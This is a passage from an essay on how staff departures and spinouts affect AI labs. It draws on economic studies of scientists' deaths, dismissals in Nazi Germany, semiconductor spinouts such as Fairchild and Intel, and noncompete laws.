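The founders' new employers had that computing power, but most of them got less from it than Google did. MAI-1-preview, the first large model from Suleyman's group at Microsoft, entered the Chatbot Arena ranking in 13th place in August 2025. Amazon's own models haven't led the field either. Still, the Microsoft deal replaced Inflection, a weak competitor, with a potentially stronger one, because Microsoft's lab is trying to build frontier models with far more money than Inflection had.

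The deals may have a larger effect on people who are still deciding whether to leave a lab. The previous section's list includes 12 companies that former lab employees founded between 2019 and 2023. Two became frontier rivals, and larger companies absorbed four. Suppose a founder has a one-in-six chance of owning a share worth $1 billion and otherwise gets nothing. The average payoff is $167 million. Adding a one-in-three chance of a deal that pays the founder $100 million raises the average by only a fifth, to $200 million, but lowers the chance of getting nothing from 83% to 50%. A cautious person would care much more about the second change. Investors benefit in a similar way, which should make new companies easier to fund.

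Ordinary employees can't count on the same protection. Google's deal left out most of Windsurf's roughly 250 staff, and they shared in a payout only because Cognition bought the rest of the company. If employees expect founders to leave without them, startups will have to pay more to recruit. According to the law firm Proskauer, FTC commissioner Mark Meador worries that such deals concentrate talent in the dominant companies and lead people to abandon their startups.

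Ten of the 22 companies in the list were founded in 2024 or later, after these deals began. The prospect of a payout may have encouraged people to leave, but investors were also offering founders record sums in those years, which could explain the increase on its own. Many of the new founders turned down very high pay to start their companies, so the chance of being hired back was probably not their main reason for doing so.

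Blocking the deals would reduce this encouragement but would not keep researchers at startups. A company can still hire people individually without paying for a licence, as OpenAI did when it rehired three founders and researchers from Thinking Machines Lab. Investors would then get nothing, and might be more reluctant to fund a team that could leave at any time. Stricter rules could therefore mean fewer new labs, even though regulators want to protect startups as competitors.

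## What sudden losses of scientists did to those left behind

When a scientist or inventor dies unexpectedly, the people who had worked with them produce about 8% or 9% less on average over the following years. The output of colleagues who had not worked with them seems to fall little or not at all. If departures from an AI lab had effects of this size, the researchers who stayed would lose a few weeks of progress a year, or a month or two if all of them had worked closely with the people who left.

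### Why deaths and dismissals make better evidence

Economists use sudden deaths and the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists as natural experiments, comparing people who lost a colleague with similar people who didn't. These losses didn't depend on how well a lab or department was doing, whereas researchers tend to resign from labs that are already in trouble.

Scientists who die cannot start rival labs, so these studies isolate what the people left behind lose. Studies of firms whose staff left to compete also include the effect of the new rival. A death should do more harm than a resignation, because a scientist who changes jobs may keep publishing papers that former colleagues can read, though this difference shrinks as AI labs publish less.

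### Coauthors of eminent life scientists

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. On average, these stars died at 57 and had published about 140 papers. The economists followed 5,267 of the stars' coauthors on US medical school faculties. They matched nearly all of these coauthors with scientists of similar career age and publication record who had worked with a star who was still alive.

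After a star scientist died, the coauthors' output fell by about 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite its journal. Their output of papers written without the star fell by just over 5%, so they lost more than the star's contributions to joint papers. The decline took three or four years to become statistically clear, and the coauthors showed no sign of recovering, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. As a check, the economists assigned invented dates of death to the comparison group and found no effect.

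Most of these pairs were no longer working together. On average they had written fewer than three papers together, the last one nine years before the death. Coauthors who had written ten or more papers with the star did not lose significantly more than the others. Working on the same subject mattered more. The quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's lost about 17%, while the rest lost 6% to 7%, according to the paper's regression estimates.

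Coauthors also seemed to lose more when the star's work had been heavily cited, but not when the star had won unusually large grants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors lost a source of ideas rather than access to money. Coauthors at the star's own institution fared no worse than those elsewhere, although the institution may have acted to offset the loss. If AI research works the same way, a star's former collaborators at other companies could lose as much as those at the star's own company.

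### Inventors who lost a partner

AI labs employ many people who are not stars, so a study of ordinary inventors may be a better guide. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared 14,150 co-inventors of the dead with 13,350 co-inventors of the living.

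Eight years after an inventor's death, the surviving co-inventors were earning about $7,000 a year less than they otherwise would have, a loss of 4%. Their patent output, weighted by citations, was down 15%. Averaged over all the years after the death, their patent output fell by about 9%, close to the figure for life scientists.

Jaravel and colleagues also examined inventors who had worked at the dead inventor's firm but had not invented anything with them, and concluded that disruption at the firm did not explain the co-inventors' losses. Co-inventors lost more if they had worked more closely with the dead inventor, and most of the loss was in inventions the two would have made together. The economists attribute this to team-specific capital, their term for knowledge specific to a team. It seems to grow as people complete projects together, rather than existing from the start because they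 suit each other.

Close collaboration mattered much more for these inventors than for the life scientists. One likely reason is that many of the life scientists ran their own laboratories, with their own grants and staff, while a typical inventor belonged to a single team. People who train large models also work in teams on shared projects, so they are probably more like the inventors.

Teams can survive a change of employer, however. Jaravel and colleagues looked at teams that had applied for a patent in 2002 and at the other patents their members applied for between 1997 and 2007. About 30% of those other patents included another member of the same team. The share was still 22% among patents with a different owner from the 2002 patent, which usually meant a different employer. This supports the idea that researchers who leave an AI lab together take much of their team-specific knowledge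 with them.

### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included university staff. Some science departments lost several people at once, while others lost nobody. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used this difference between departments in three studies. The dismissals resemble an exodus from an AI lab more closely than the deaths of individual scientists do, because they removed groups of people.

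In the first study, *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger compared mathematics doctoral students whose departments lost eminent professors with those whose departments didn't, before and after the dismissals. An increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's faculty raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 points.

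Established scientists depended much less on the people around them. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who stayed in departments that lost colleagues, even eminent ones, were about as productive afterwards as those in departments that lost nobody. Losing a coauthor did have an effect, however. Jaravel and colleagues cite Waldinger's estimate that losing one of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

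Experienced scientists can carry on without a colleague more easily than students can without a teacher. The same may be true of AI labs, where new researchers learn from senior ones how to train large models. If the people who leave were the best teachers, some of the damage would appear only years later, when the junior researchers should have been ready to take over. At OpenAI, the second tier of researchers who built GPT-4 already had years to learn from the people who left for Anthropic.

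In the third study, *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared how the output of German science departments changed after they lost scientists to the dismissals and buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times as much as losing 10% of its buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the loss of scientists reduced their output for decades. Losing star scientists reduced output the most, because they attract other good scientists.

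This is consistent with the finding that colleagues carried on as before. A department loses the work of the people it dismissed, and if their replacements are weaker, it does worse even though the remaining staff are as productive as ever. Frontier labs could suffer the same way. Researchers often join a lab, and investors back it, because of who already works there, so losing a famous researcher may make the next one harder to hire.

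The comparison with buildings is less useful for AI, because nobody can train a frontier model without a data centre, while a physicist whose institute has been bombed can still do theory at home. German universities were also unusually badly placed to find replacements, since the government had expelled many of the best candidates, whereas an AI lab that loses a senior researcher can try to hire one from a competitor.

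### How firms replace workers who die

Jäger and Heining, in *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022), studied about 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. Compared with similar firms where nobody had died, the affected firms paid their remaining workers more and were more likely to keep them. These effects lasted for several years. Firms would have had no reason to raise pay or hold on to their existing workers if they could have immediately hired equally good outsiders.

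When a worker died, pay rose for coworkers in the same occupation, who could take over some of the work. Pay fell for coworkers in other occupations if the person who died was a manager or highly skilled, which suggests their work had become less valuable without that person. Firms hired fewer outsiders when the local market for the dead worker's occupation was small.

The market for people who can lead the training of a frontier model is very small, if the investor in the Brookings essay was right that only about 100 people once knew how to make one. But AI companies recruit worldwide and can offer pay that a small German firm could not. The study also measures wages and hiring, so it can't show how much a firm's output fell while it looked for a replacement.

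### When outsiders moved in

A star scientist's death can also make room for others. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happened to research fields after 452 eminent life scientists died. They used an algorithm that groups papers by subject to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been active, and compared them with about 31,000 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

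The number of papers by the star's collaborators in these subfields fell by 20.7%. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and because these other scientists wrote far more of the papers to begin with, they made up for the whole decline within five years. (Collaborators may simply have moved to other topics, so the 20.7% isn't comparable with the 8% fall in a coauthor's total output.)

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established competitors. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer research and seldom cited the star. Their papers were especially likely to be highly cited. The effect was strongest where the star had been most eminent, although hardly any of the stars controlled journals or grant committees. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous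 scientist in their own subject.

Something similar can happen inside a lab, where a powerful research leader may keep out people with different ideas. Greg Brockman's larger technical role at OpenAI after the Amodeis left may be an example. But outsiders can't simply start working in a frontier lab, as they can in an academic subject. The economists warn that where research needs expensive equipment, the people who control that equipment will probably favour insiders. When they looked separately at subfields with many large clinical trials, the closest thing in medicine to such research, they found effects of similar size but had too few cases to be confident. They also leave open whether their findings apply to research in companies.

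The newcomers published more in the subfield of the star scientist who had died, but less elsewhere, and their total output did not rise. OpenAI similarly shifted part of its loss to other labs when it hired from Google and DeepMind for GPT-4.

### AI professors who left for industry

The closest study in AI looks at universities. Technology companies hired many AI professors during the 2010s. AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, counted 42 departures from North American universities to industry in 2018 and 33 in 2019. Carnegie Mellon University lost the most, with 16 between 2004 and 2019.

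Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied how the departures of AI professors affected students at the universities they left. Jin presented early work at a Stanford workshop in 2019 and argued that the departures would reduce the number of future AI entrepreneurs, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020). Gofman and Jin's published paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), compares universities that lost more AI professors between 2004 and 2018 with those that lost fewer or none. Students from the universities that lost more later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was clearest when the professors had tenure, worked at top universities or specialised in deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI.

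Gofman and Jin's results fit Waldinger's finding that students suffer when good professors leave. But Gofman and Jin measured entrepreneurship, not research output, so their results can't show whether the universities produced less or worse AI research. The professors also chose to leave, so other changes at their universities or in their cities could explain the results. Gofman and Jin checked for this and thought it unlikely, but voluntary departures are still a less clean test than sudden deaths. Companies were also hiring AI graduates at the time, and some students who might have founded startups could have followed their professors into well-paid jobs.

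If the finding holds more widely, it complicates the idea that departures create new competitors. A senior researcher who leaves to found a company adds one startup at once, but may also stop training people who would have founded others. The many companies started by former OpenAI and DeepMind staff show that frontier labs train future founders too.

### A rough estimate for an AI lab

Suppose that several senior researchers leave a lab, and that 30% of those who stay had worked closely with them. A low estimate of each close collaborator's loss is 8%, from the life scientists. A high one is 15%, from the inventors eight years after the death. If everyone else works as well as before, the lab's research output falls by:

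30% × 8% = 2.4% (low) or 30% × 15% = 4.5% (high)

After the departures, a project that would have taken 12 months takes nine to 17 days longer. Even if all the remaining researchers had worked closely with those who left, it would take only one to two months longer.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about 20 months after Dario Amodei left. If everyone who stayed had been 8% to 15% less productive over that period, OpenAI would have lost 1.6 to 3 months of work. GPT-4 came out 19 months later than it would have at OpenAI's earlier pace, so the lost work could explain only a small part of that delay.

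The estimate leaves out the work that the leavers would have done, which could be a much larger loss. If ten people leave a lab of 200 and nobody replaces them, the lab loses 5% of its output if they were average researchers, or about 21% if each was as productive as five colleagues. (Adding this to the collaborators' loss would count some work twice, because the 8% includes papers written with the star.) So how quickly the lab finds good replacements probably matters more than the harm to the leavers' collaborators. Frontier labs can find them much faster than universities, which may take a year or more to appoint a professor.

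Computing power should also reduce the effect of departures. Jeff Dean has said that algorithms and data contribute at least as much as hardware to each new generation of models. If half of a lab's progress comes from better hardware, the loss of 2.4% to 4.5% shrinks to roughly 1.2% to 2.3%. This assumes that the lab uses its chips as well as before, which is doubtful if the people who ran its training systems are among those who left.

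The loss would probably appear sooner in AI than it did in the life sciences. Jaravel and colleagues found that inventors' output fell gradually mainly in technologies where inventions take a long time, and fell faster elsewhere. An AI lab may release several models a year, so the effect could appear within months.

Losing a whole group could also do more damage than these figures suggest. A professor who loses one coauthor can turn to others, but OpenAI lost most of the small group that had run GPT-3's pre-training experiments. A frontier model is also a single product built by many people, so a serious problem in one part of a training run can hold up everyone, whereas life scientists can still publish their own papers when a colleague's is late.

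## Spinouts in semiconductors and other industries

Semiconductor companies lost staff to new rivals decades before AI labs did. In that industry and several others, firms often did worse after senior people left to compete with them, though many of those firms were already badly run. Studies of American state laws suggest that an economy as a whole produces more inventions when people can easily leave their employers. That may not hold for frontier AI, where a new company needs far more money than a chip company did in the 1960s.

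### Shockley Semiconductor

William Shockley, one of three Bell Labs scientists who invented the transistor, started a company in what is now Silicon Valley in the mid-1950s with backing from the businessman Arnold Beckman. Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley*, describes him as a brilliant scientist, an excellent judge of talent and a dysfunctional manager. Shockley dropped his company's work on silicon transistors in favour of his own device, the four-layer diode, which proved hard to manufacture.

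Eight employees of Shockley's company asked Beckman to put someone else in charge. He didn't, and in September 1957 they resigned and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1956*, many other employees, from technicians to people with doctorates, soon followed them, and Shockley's company never made a profit.

Shockley's company was unprofitable even before the eight left, but their departure took away its best chance of success. Fairchild pursued the silicon transistors that Shockley had given up on, and by 1960 it had 5% of the market. Shockley had hired people who could build a leading chip company, and they might have built it for him under another manager. Bad management explains both the resignations and the company's failure, and the resignations made that failure very hard to reverse.

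*The Coevolution of Technologies and Institutions* (2018) points out that Texas Instruments, which was also working on silicon, was not as badly managed as Shockley's company and never had mass resignations. Texas Instruments led the industry for most of the next three decades.

### Fairchild and the companies its staff founded

Fairchild invented the manufacturing process that every chipmaker later adopted, and it developed the integrated circuit, which puts many components on one chip, at about the same time as Texas Instruments. Its staff soon began to leave, and in 1961 two groups founded Amelco and Signetics because Fairchild was slow to pursue integrated circuits. Fairchild hesitated because early integrated circuits performed worse than circuits made of separate parts, and because it feared competing with its customers.

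These exits did no visible harm to Fairchild, whose share of the market rose from 5% in 1960 to 13% in 1966, and they may even have helped. Klepper writes that once Fairchild saw how well the new companies were doing, it made its own push into integrated circuits and captured 30% of that market. The spinouts seem to have sped up the company their founders left, much as OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing about Anthropic's chatbot. But Fairchild had helped invent the integrated circuit, so it would presumably have made the same push eventually.

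The exits of the late 1960s were more serious. Charles Sporck, the head of production, left in 1967 to run National Semiconductor. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore founded Intel in 1968. Moore had been Fairchild's head of research, and Noyce had run Fairchild during the six years of its most dramatic growth, according to *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968*. Jerry Sanders, the head of marketing, left in 1969 and founded AMD.

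The table gives each company's share of sales among North American firms that sold chips to others. The 1966 figures come from a different source than the later ones.

| Company | Spinouts by 1986 | 1966 | 1975 | 1980 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild | 24 | 13% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| National | 9 | | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Intel | 6 | | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| Signetics | 5 | | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Texas Instruments | 3 | 17% | 20% | 19% | 18% |
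| Motorola | 2 | 12% | 8% | 11% | 13% |

Fairchild had by far the most spinouts and the steepest decline, and National bought what was left of it in 1987. But National, Intel and Signetics also each lost people to several new companies and still kept or increased their market share, so chip companies could evidently survive a steady loss of founders. Klepper's counts for Texas Instruments and Motorola include only their larger spinouts, so those two may have lost more people than the table shows.

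Unlike the others, Fairchild lost the heads of the company, research, production and marketing within about two years, and had serious problems before they left. It led the industry in research on MOS chips, which can hold many more transistors, but failed to turn them into products because it kept research separate from manufacturing. Moore left partly out of frustration with this. The parent company, a camera and instrument maker across the country, was also unwilling to give managers more than a few stock options.

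So Fairchild had begun to decline internally before the departures, though its sales may not have fallen yet. Klepper thinks the defections then weakened it further, and he is surely right. OpenAI responded to departures by promoting its own people in 2021 and 2024, whereas Fairchild's owner brought in Lester Hogan from Motorola. Hogan installed new managers, which drove Sanders out.

The exits look much better for the industry as a whole. By 1975 National, Intel, Signetics and AMD together had 24% of the market, and Fairchild still had 9%. Current and former Fairchild employees were therefore running companies with a third of the market, compared with 13% when most of them worked at Fairchild. Intel's early work on MOS memory chips also opened a market that many other firms then entered. Market shares can't show whether the whole industry moved faster, but they do show that the people who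 left were worth more outside Fairchild than inside it.

One departure also led to others. Klepper counts 24 companies whose main founder came straight from Fairchild, while a broader genealogy from 1986, cited by the Computer History Museum, traces 126 to it. *Spinoffs and the Mobility of U.S. Merchant Semiconductor Inventors* (Cheyre, Klepper and Veloso, 2015) uses patents to track inventors between employers. It concludes that inventors in Silicon Valley changed jobs more often than those elsewhere largely because so many spinouts started there. This was true even before the industry had clustered in the region. A firm whose employees leave to start a competitor should therefore expect to lose others too, as OpenAI did when researchers kept moving to Anthropic for years.

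Moore gave his own account of these events in *Learning the Silicon Valley Way* (2001), written with Davis. They argue that the region grew because people learned, one company at a time, how to manage science for profit, including how to reward the scientists. They also stress that the technical opportunity was enormous, and play down military spending and the nearby universities. Moore had an obvious interest in presenting his departures as lessons learned, but his account fits the others. If it is right, part of what Intel's founders took from Fairchild was knowledge of its mistakes, which Fairchild could have used just as well.

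### Why people leave good firms

Klepper had noticed that the founders of successful spinouts often said they had left to pursue an idea their employer had rejected. Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, turned this observation into a mathematical theory.

In their model, a firm has to choose a strategy, x, without knowing the best one, θ. The further its choice is from the best, the less the firm is worth:

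value = A − (θ − x)²

A is what the firm would be worth with a perfect strategy. Each manager receives imperfect information about θ, tells the others what they think, and revises their view in light of what the others say. The firm then follows a weighted average of everyone's opinion. A manager who thinks that the best strategy is Δ away from the chosen one believes the firm is losing Δ² in value, and leaves when this reaches the cost of starting a company, k:

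leave if Δ² ≥ k

Suppose the firm chooses a strategy of 2 and one manager is convinced the right choice is 6. She thinks the mistake costs the firm 16. If a new company costs 10 to set up, she leaves, and if it costs 20, she stays. Even at a setup cost of 10, she would stay if her colleagues compromised on a strategy of 4, because she would then put the firm's loss at only 4.

Under fairly general conditions, people who keep exchanging honest opinions end up agreeing, so Klepper and Thompson have to explain why the disagreement in their model lasts. They assume that some firms have one manager who is better informed than the rest, and that the other managers can't tell that she is. The other managers therefore give her views no extra weight, while she trusts her own views more than theirs.

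The theory makes several predictions that matter for AI labs:

- Better firms have more spinouts. The well-informed manager improves the firm while she is there, even though her colleagues undervalue her.
- Better firms have better spinouts, because the same person has contributed to both. On average the spinout also does better than the firm she left.
- A firm slips relative to similar firms before the spinout, not just after it. Misleading information pulls the firm's strategy away from the best one, and this is also what widens the disagreement.
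- A takeover or a new chief executive makes a spinout more likely, since either can reduce the influence of the managers already there.

The semiconductor record fits most of this. Companies that were ever among the 20 largest produced a spinout about once every 10 years of operation, while smaller companies produced one about once every 28 years. Of the spinouts from the larger companies, 26% reached the top 20, compared with 11% of spinouts from smaller companies. The difference in success rates is not statistically significant, but the two successful spinouts from smaller companies both had founders who had previously worked at a large one.

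The reasons people gave for leaving fit too. Klepper traced the origins of 13 leading Silicon Valley spinouts. Six involved a dispute or frustration over technology, six a conflict over management or pay, and one personal tensions. But these accounts rely heavily on what the founders said, and successful founders tend to remember their old employers as wrong. The sample also leaves out founders whose employers were right to reject their ideas.

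Several AI departures follow this pattern. Google's executives refused to release the chatbot that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built, and Dario Amodei disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities and who should set them. Thompson and Chen's *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* offers a related theory, that people also leave to continue work their firm is abandoning. This fits Yann LeCun's exit from Meta, since his company grew out of a project that was becoming less of a priority there.

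The third prediction matters most here because it means that a firm can fall behind around the time of a departure without the departure having caused it. Comparing a lab with its rivals before and after a departure would then mislead, just as it does when researchers flee a lab in trouble. The theory can't settle how much the departure itself hurts the firm, though. Klepper and Thompson deliberately leave out competition between the new firm and the old one. Their model does imply some loss, since the firm no longer has its best-informed manager, but only because it assumes she was right.

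Early carmaking shows how hard it is to separate the effect of departures from the effect of the management decisions that prompted them, even when the order of events is clear. Ransom Olds gave an investor control of his engine company to fund its move into cars. The company then built the industry's first big seller, but Olds was forced out in 1904 after arguing with the investor over larger cars and manufacturing defects. It still had 26% of the market in 1905. The next year its sales manager and chief engineer left because the owners had withdrawn support for their new model, and by 1910 the company was no longer among the leaders. Sales declined after Olds left, but by then the investor and his son, who had little manufacturing experience, were making the decisions, and those decisions also drove people away.

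### What happened to the firms people left

Other researchers have measured how much departures harm the firms people leave, using data from many firms. The most severe harm appears in professional services. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, used 50 years of records on Silicon Valley law firms and their founders. When a lawyer left to start a new firm, the old firm became more likely to fail, while the new one benefited from what its founder had learned at the old one. Phillips interprets this as a transfer of resources and working methods from the old firm to the new one.

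In *Competitive Implications of Interfirm Mobility*, Wezel, Cattani and Pennings (2006) studied whether Dutch accounting firms between 1880 and 1986 were more likely to close after losing partners to a competitor. The risk was greater when the partners left as a group, founded a new firm instead of joining an existing one, or stayed in the same area. Those conditions describe most of the famous AI spinouts fairly well.

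*Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?* (Campbell, Ganco, Franco and Agarwal, 2012) used US Census data linking legal-services firms to their employees, and found that losing people to a new firm hurt the old one more than losing them to an established firm. Founding a company is usually a bigger step than changing jobs, so founders may simply be better employees, whom any firm would miss more. High earners were indeed less likely to leave than their colleagues, but more likely to start a firm if they did. The difference in harm remained after accounting for the differences between leavers that the data could show. One plausible reason is that a founder needs a whole working practice and takes colleagues, clients and methods along, whereas an established firm already has its own.

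This evidence suggests that Shazeer's move to OpenAI in 2026 will hurt Google less than a spinout by people of his ability would. But an AI researcher who joins an established lab can immediately use its chips, which a lawyer doesn't need, so such moves could be more harmful in AI than in law.

The results for disk-drive makers are more encouraging. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi, Franco and Sarkar, 2004) examines which of these firms had spinouts and how the spinouts performed. According to Klepper and Thompson's summary, firms with better technology had more spinouts, even after allowing for size, and those spinouts also had better technology. But the study is mainly about how firms produce spinouts, not how spinouts affect their parent firms.

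In *A Good Riddance?*, McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee also used disk drives to study how spinouts affect the firms their founders leave. A spinout was generally followed by better technology at the old firm. If the spinout was technologically sophisticated, the old firm did worse at first but eventually overtook firms that had no spinouts. Both the early loss and the later gain were larger when the spinout was more successful.

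They suggest two reasons for the gain. A departure can push a firm to drop habits that no longer suit its market. A successful spinout also shows ambitious people that they can learn their trade at the old firm, which helps it recruit. The first reason may apply to Google, which merged its rival labs and dropped much of its caution about chatbots after Shazeer and others had left, though ChatGPT prompted both changes. The second may help explain why OpenAI has always been able to replace people who leave.

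These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different outcomes. Phillips and the Dutch study measured whether firms survived, while the disk-drive study measured how good their technology was. A firm can improve its products and still lose customers to a former employee. The industries also differ in what departing employees can take with them. When a lawyer's clients follow her, the old firm loses the business that the new one gains, but a disk-drive maker keeps its designs, patents and factories when an engineer leaves. AI labs are more like disk-drive makers in this respect, because their models, code and chips stay behind and their customers rarely know who the researchers are.

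A small partnership that loses several partners may not survive long enough to benefit from the shake-up, but a large technology company usually will. A firm can also buy the spinout. General Motors pushed out its founder, William Durant, who then founded Chevrolet. Five years later, General Motors bought Chevrolet, improved it, and used it to overtake Ford.

None of these studies had departures that were close to random, as sudden deaths are. This is a particular problem for the finding that disk drive firms did well after spinouts. The disagreement theory predicts that better firms have better spinouts and also slip just before them. If so, a firm could do badly around the time of the exit and well some years later even if the exit had no effect. The evidence of harm in law and accounting has a similar weakness, because partners have good reason to leave a firm that they expect to fail.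 The finding that a firm is hurt more when people leave to found a new firm than when they move to an established one is somewhat more reliable, since both groups had left. It would be wrong only if people chose between the two for reasons connected with their old firm's prospects, which is possible.

### What noncompete laws show

Whether an industry gains when people can leave is a separate question from whether a departure harms one firm. One way to study it is to compare places with different rules on noncompete clauses, but those places may also differ in other ways that affect spinouts. In Klepper's data, semiconductor companies in Silicon Valley produced larger spinouts four times as often per year of operation as companies elsewhere. California doesn't enforce noncompetes, but Silicon Valley also had Fairchild, more venture capital, more specialised suppliers and more examples of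 people who had got rich by leaving. Among companies that reached the top 20, excluding Fairchild, the rate in Silicon Valley was twice as high as elsewhere, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) studies how noncompetes affect inventors' mobility, using a change in Michigan law that was not a response to anything inventors were doing. Michigan had refused to enforce noncompetes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while reforming the state's antitrust law. The paper uses patents to measure how often inventors changed employers before and after the repeal, and makes a difference-in-differences comparison with other states that continued to refuse enforcement.

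Relative to the other states, inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers. The effect was stronger for people whose skills were most useful to their current firm and for those who specialised in a narrow technical field. Many AI researchers fit both descriptions. The comparison can't remove the effects of events peculiar to Michigan, such as the car industry's difficult decade, so the economists also controlled for changes in that industry.

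The Michigan study shows that noncompetes keep people in their jobs, but not whether this helps or hurts innovation. It could help because firms that expect to lose their researchers may spend less on research and training, but it could also hurt because ideas spread faster and more companies start when people can move.

In *Noncompete Covenants*, Samila and Sorenson (2011) studied how increases in venture capital affected American metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002. Venture capitalists go where the opportunities are, so an area with more venture capital would have more startups even if the money had no effect. To avoid this problem, Samila and Sorenson used the investment returns of university endowments. When an endowment has a good year, it puts more money into venture capital, some of it nearby, for reasons that have little to do with how promising local inventors are.

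An increase in venture capital raised the number of patents, new firms and jobs more in states that restricted noncompetes than in states that enforced them. Venture capital seems to have more effect where workers are free to leave for new firms. The method accounts well for where the capital goes, but it is weaker at isolating the effect of the laws, because it still relies mainly on lasting differences between states. Something else about the states with weak enforcement, above all California, could make venture capital more productive there.

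The broadest evidence comes from Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*. They measured how much each change in state law from 1991 to 2014, many of them the result of court decisions, made noncompetes easier or harder to enforce. They then compared patenting in states whose law had changed with those whose law had not. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years. They also concluded that the lost patents were not merely trivial ones.

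One region's troubles are much less likely to explain the result when the comparison covers many legal changes in many states. Courts also tend to change the law when a particular dispute reaches them, regardless of how well local inventors are doing. A state-level comparison can still exaggerate the national effect if some inventors or projects move to other states. But even if such moves accounted for half the loss, strict enforcement would still considerably reduce invention in the country as a whole.

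Together these studies are strong evidence that letting people leave increases total innovation in an ordinary industry. The benefits to new firms and to everyone who learns from them seem to outweigh any drop in the old firms' investment. But Cheyre and colleagues found that spinouts made inventors more mobile even where noncompetes weren't banned, so a ban helps but isn't essential.

### Whether the same holds when computing is expensive

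AI researchers in California can already leave a lab and immediately compete with it, so the state's laws provide no further experiment. It is unclear whether the gain found in other industries also occurs in AI, where a new company needs so much computing power.

Chip companies were cheap to start. The eight who left Shockley raised $1.38 million (very roughly $16 million at today's prices), according to Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*. Noyce asked for $2.5 million (very roughly $24 million today) for Intel, and the investor Arthur Rock agreed by telephone, without a business plan, according to the Chip History Center. AMD began with $100,000. A single training run for a frontier model can now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, more than ten times what it took to found Intel.

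In the disagreement theory, expensive computing raises k, the cost of starting a company. When k is high, people leave only over large disagreements, and those with good ideas but modest disputes stay. Investors have covered much of the increase for famous researchers but are less willing to do so for people without a reputation, so expensive computing probably reduces the variety of new labs more than the number of famous ones. It also pushes founders towards cheaper work. Consistent with this, few of the AI companies founded since 2024 are trying to train a frontier model from scratch.

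High costs also create a loss that would hardly show up in the patent studies. Two small chip companies could each make progress without getting in the other's way, but if the supply of AI chips is fixed for a year or two, every chip a new lab buys is one an existing lab can't use. The computing used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, so losing half its chips to a spinout would set a lab back five to six months in the size of its largest training run, while losing 5% would set it back about two weeks. A typical spinout takes much closer to 5%, so the loss is small until a new lab becomes very large, as Anthropic and xAI have.

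A new lab may also bring in money that would otherwise have been spent outside AI, and chipmakers eventually build more chips when demand rises. In that case spinouts increase the total amount of computing, and the loss is temporary. Samila and Sorenson's result suggests that plentiful capital and people who are free to leave are especially productive in combination, and AI has had both.

Patents are also a poor measure of progress in frontier AI. Patent counts include inventions of many kinds across a whole state, and an industry can produce more patents when more firms try more things. AI companies started by former researchers are doing this in chip design, materials and robotics. But the most capable general-purpose model comes from whichever lab combines the best ideas with the largest supply of chips, so a law that raised patenting by 16% would not necessarily make that model arrive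 any sooner.

The way ideas spread probably does carry over. Fairchild seriously pursued integrated circuits after its former employees had shown that people would buy them, and it could learn this without access to their factories. AI labs can likewise learn from each other's products. If anything, they depend on this more than chip companies did, because they now publish less of their research. They can also act faster on what they learn, because they already own the computers.
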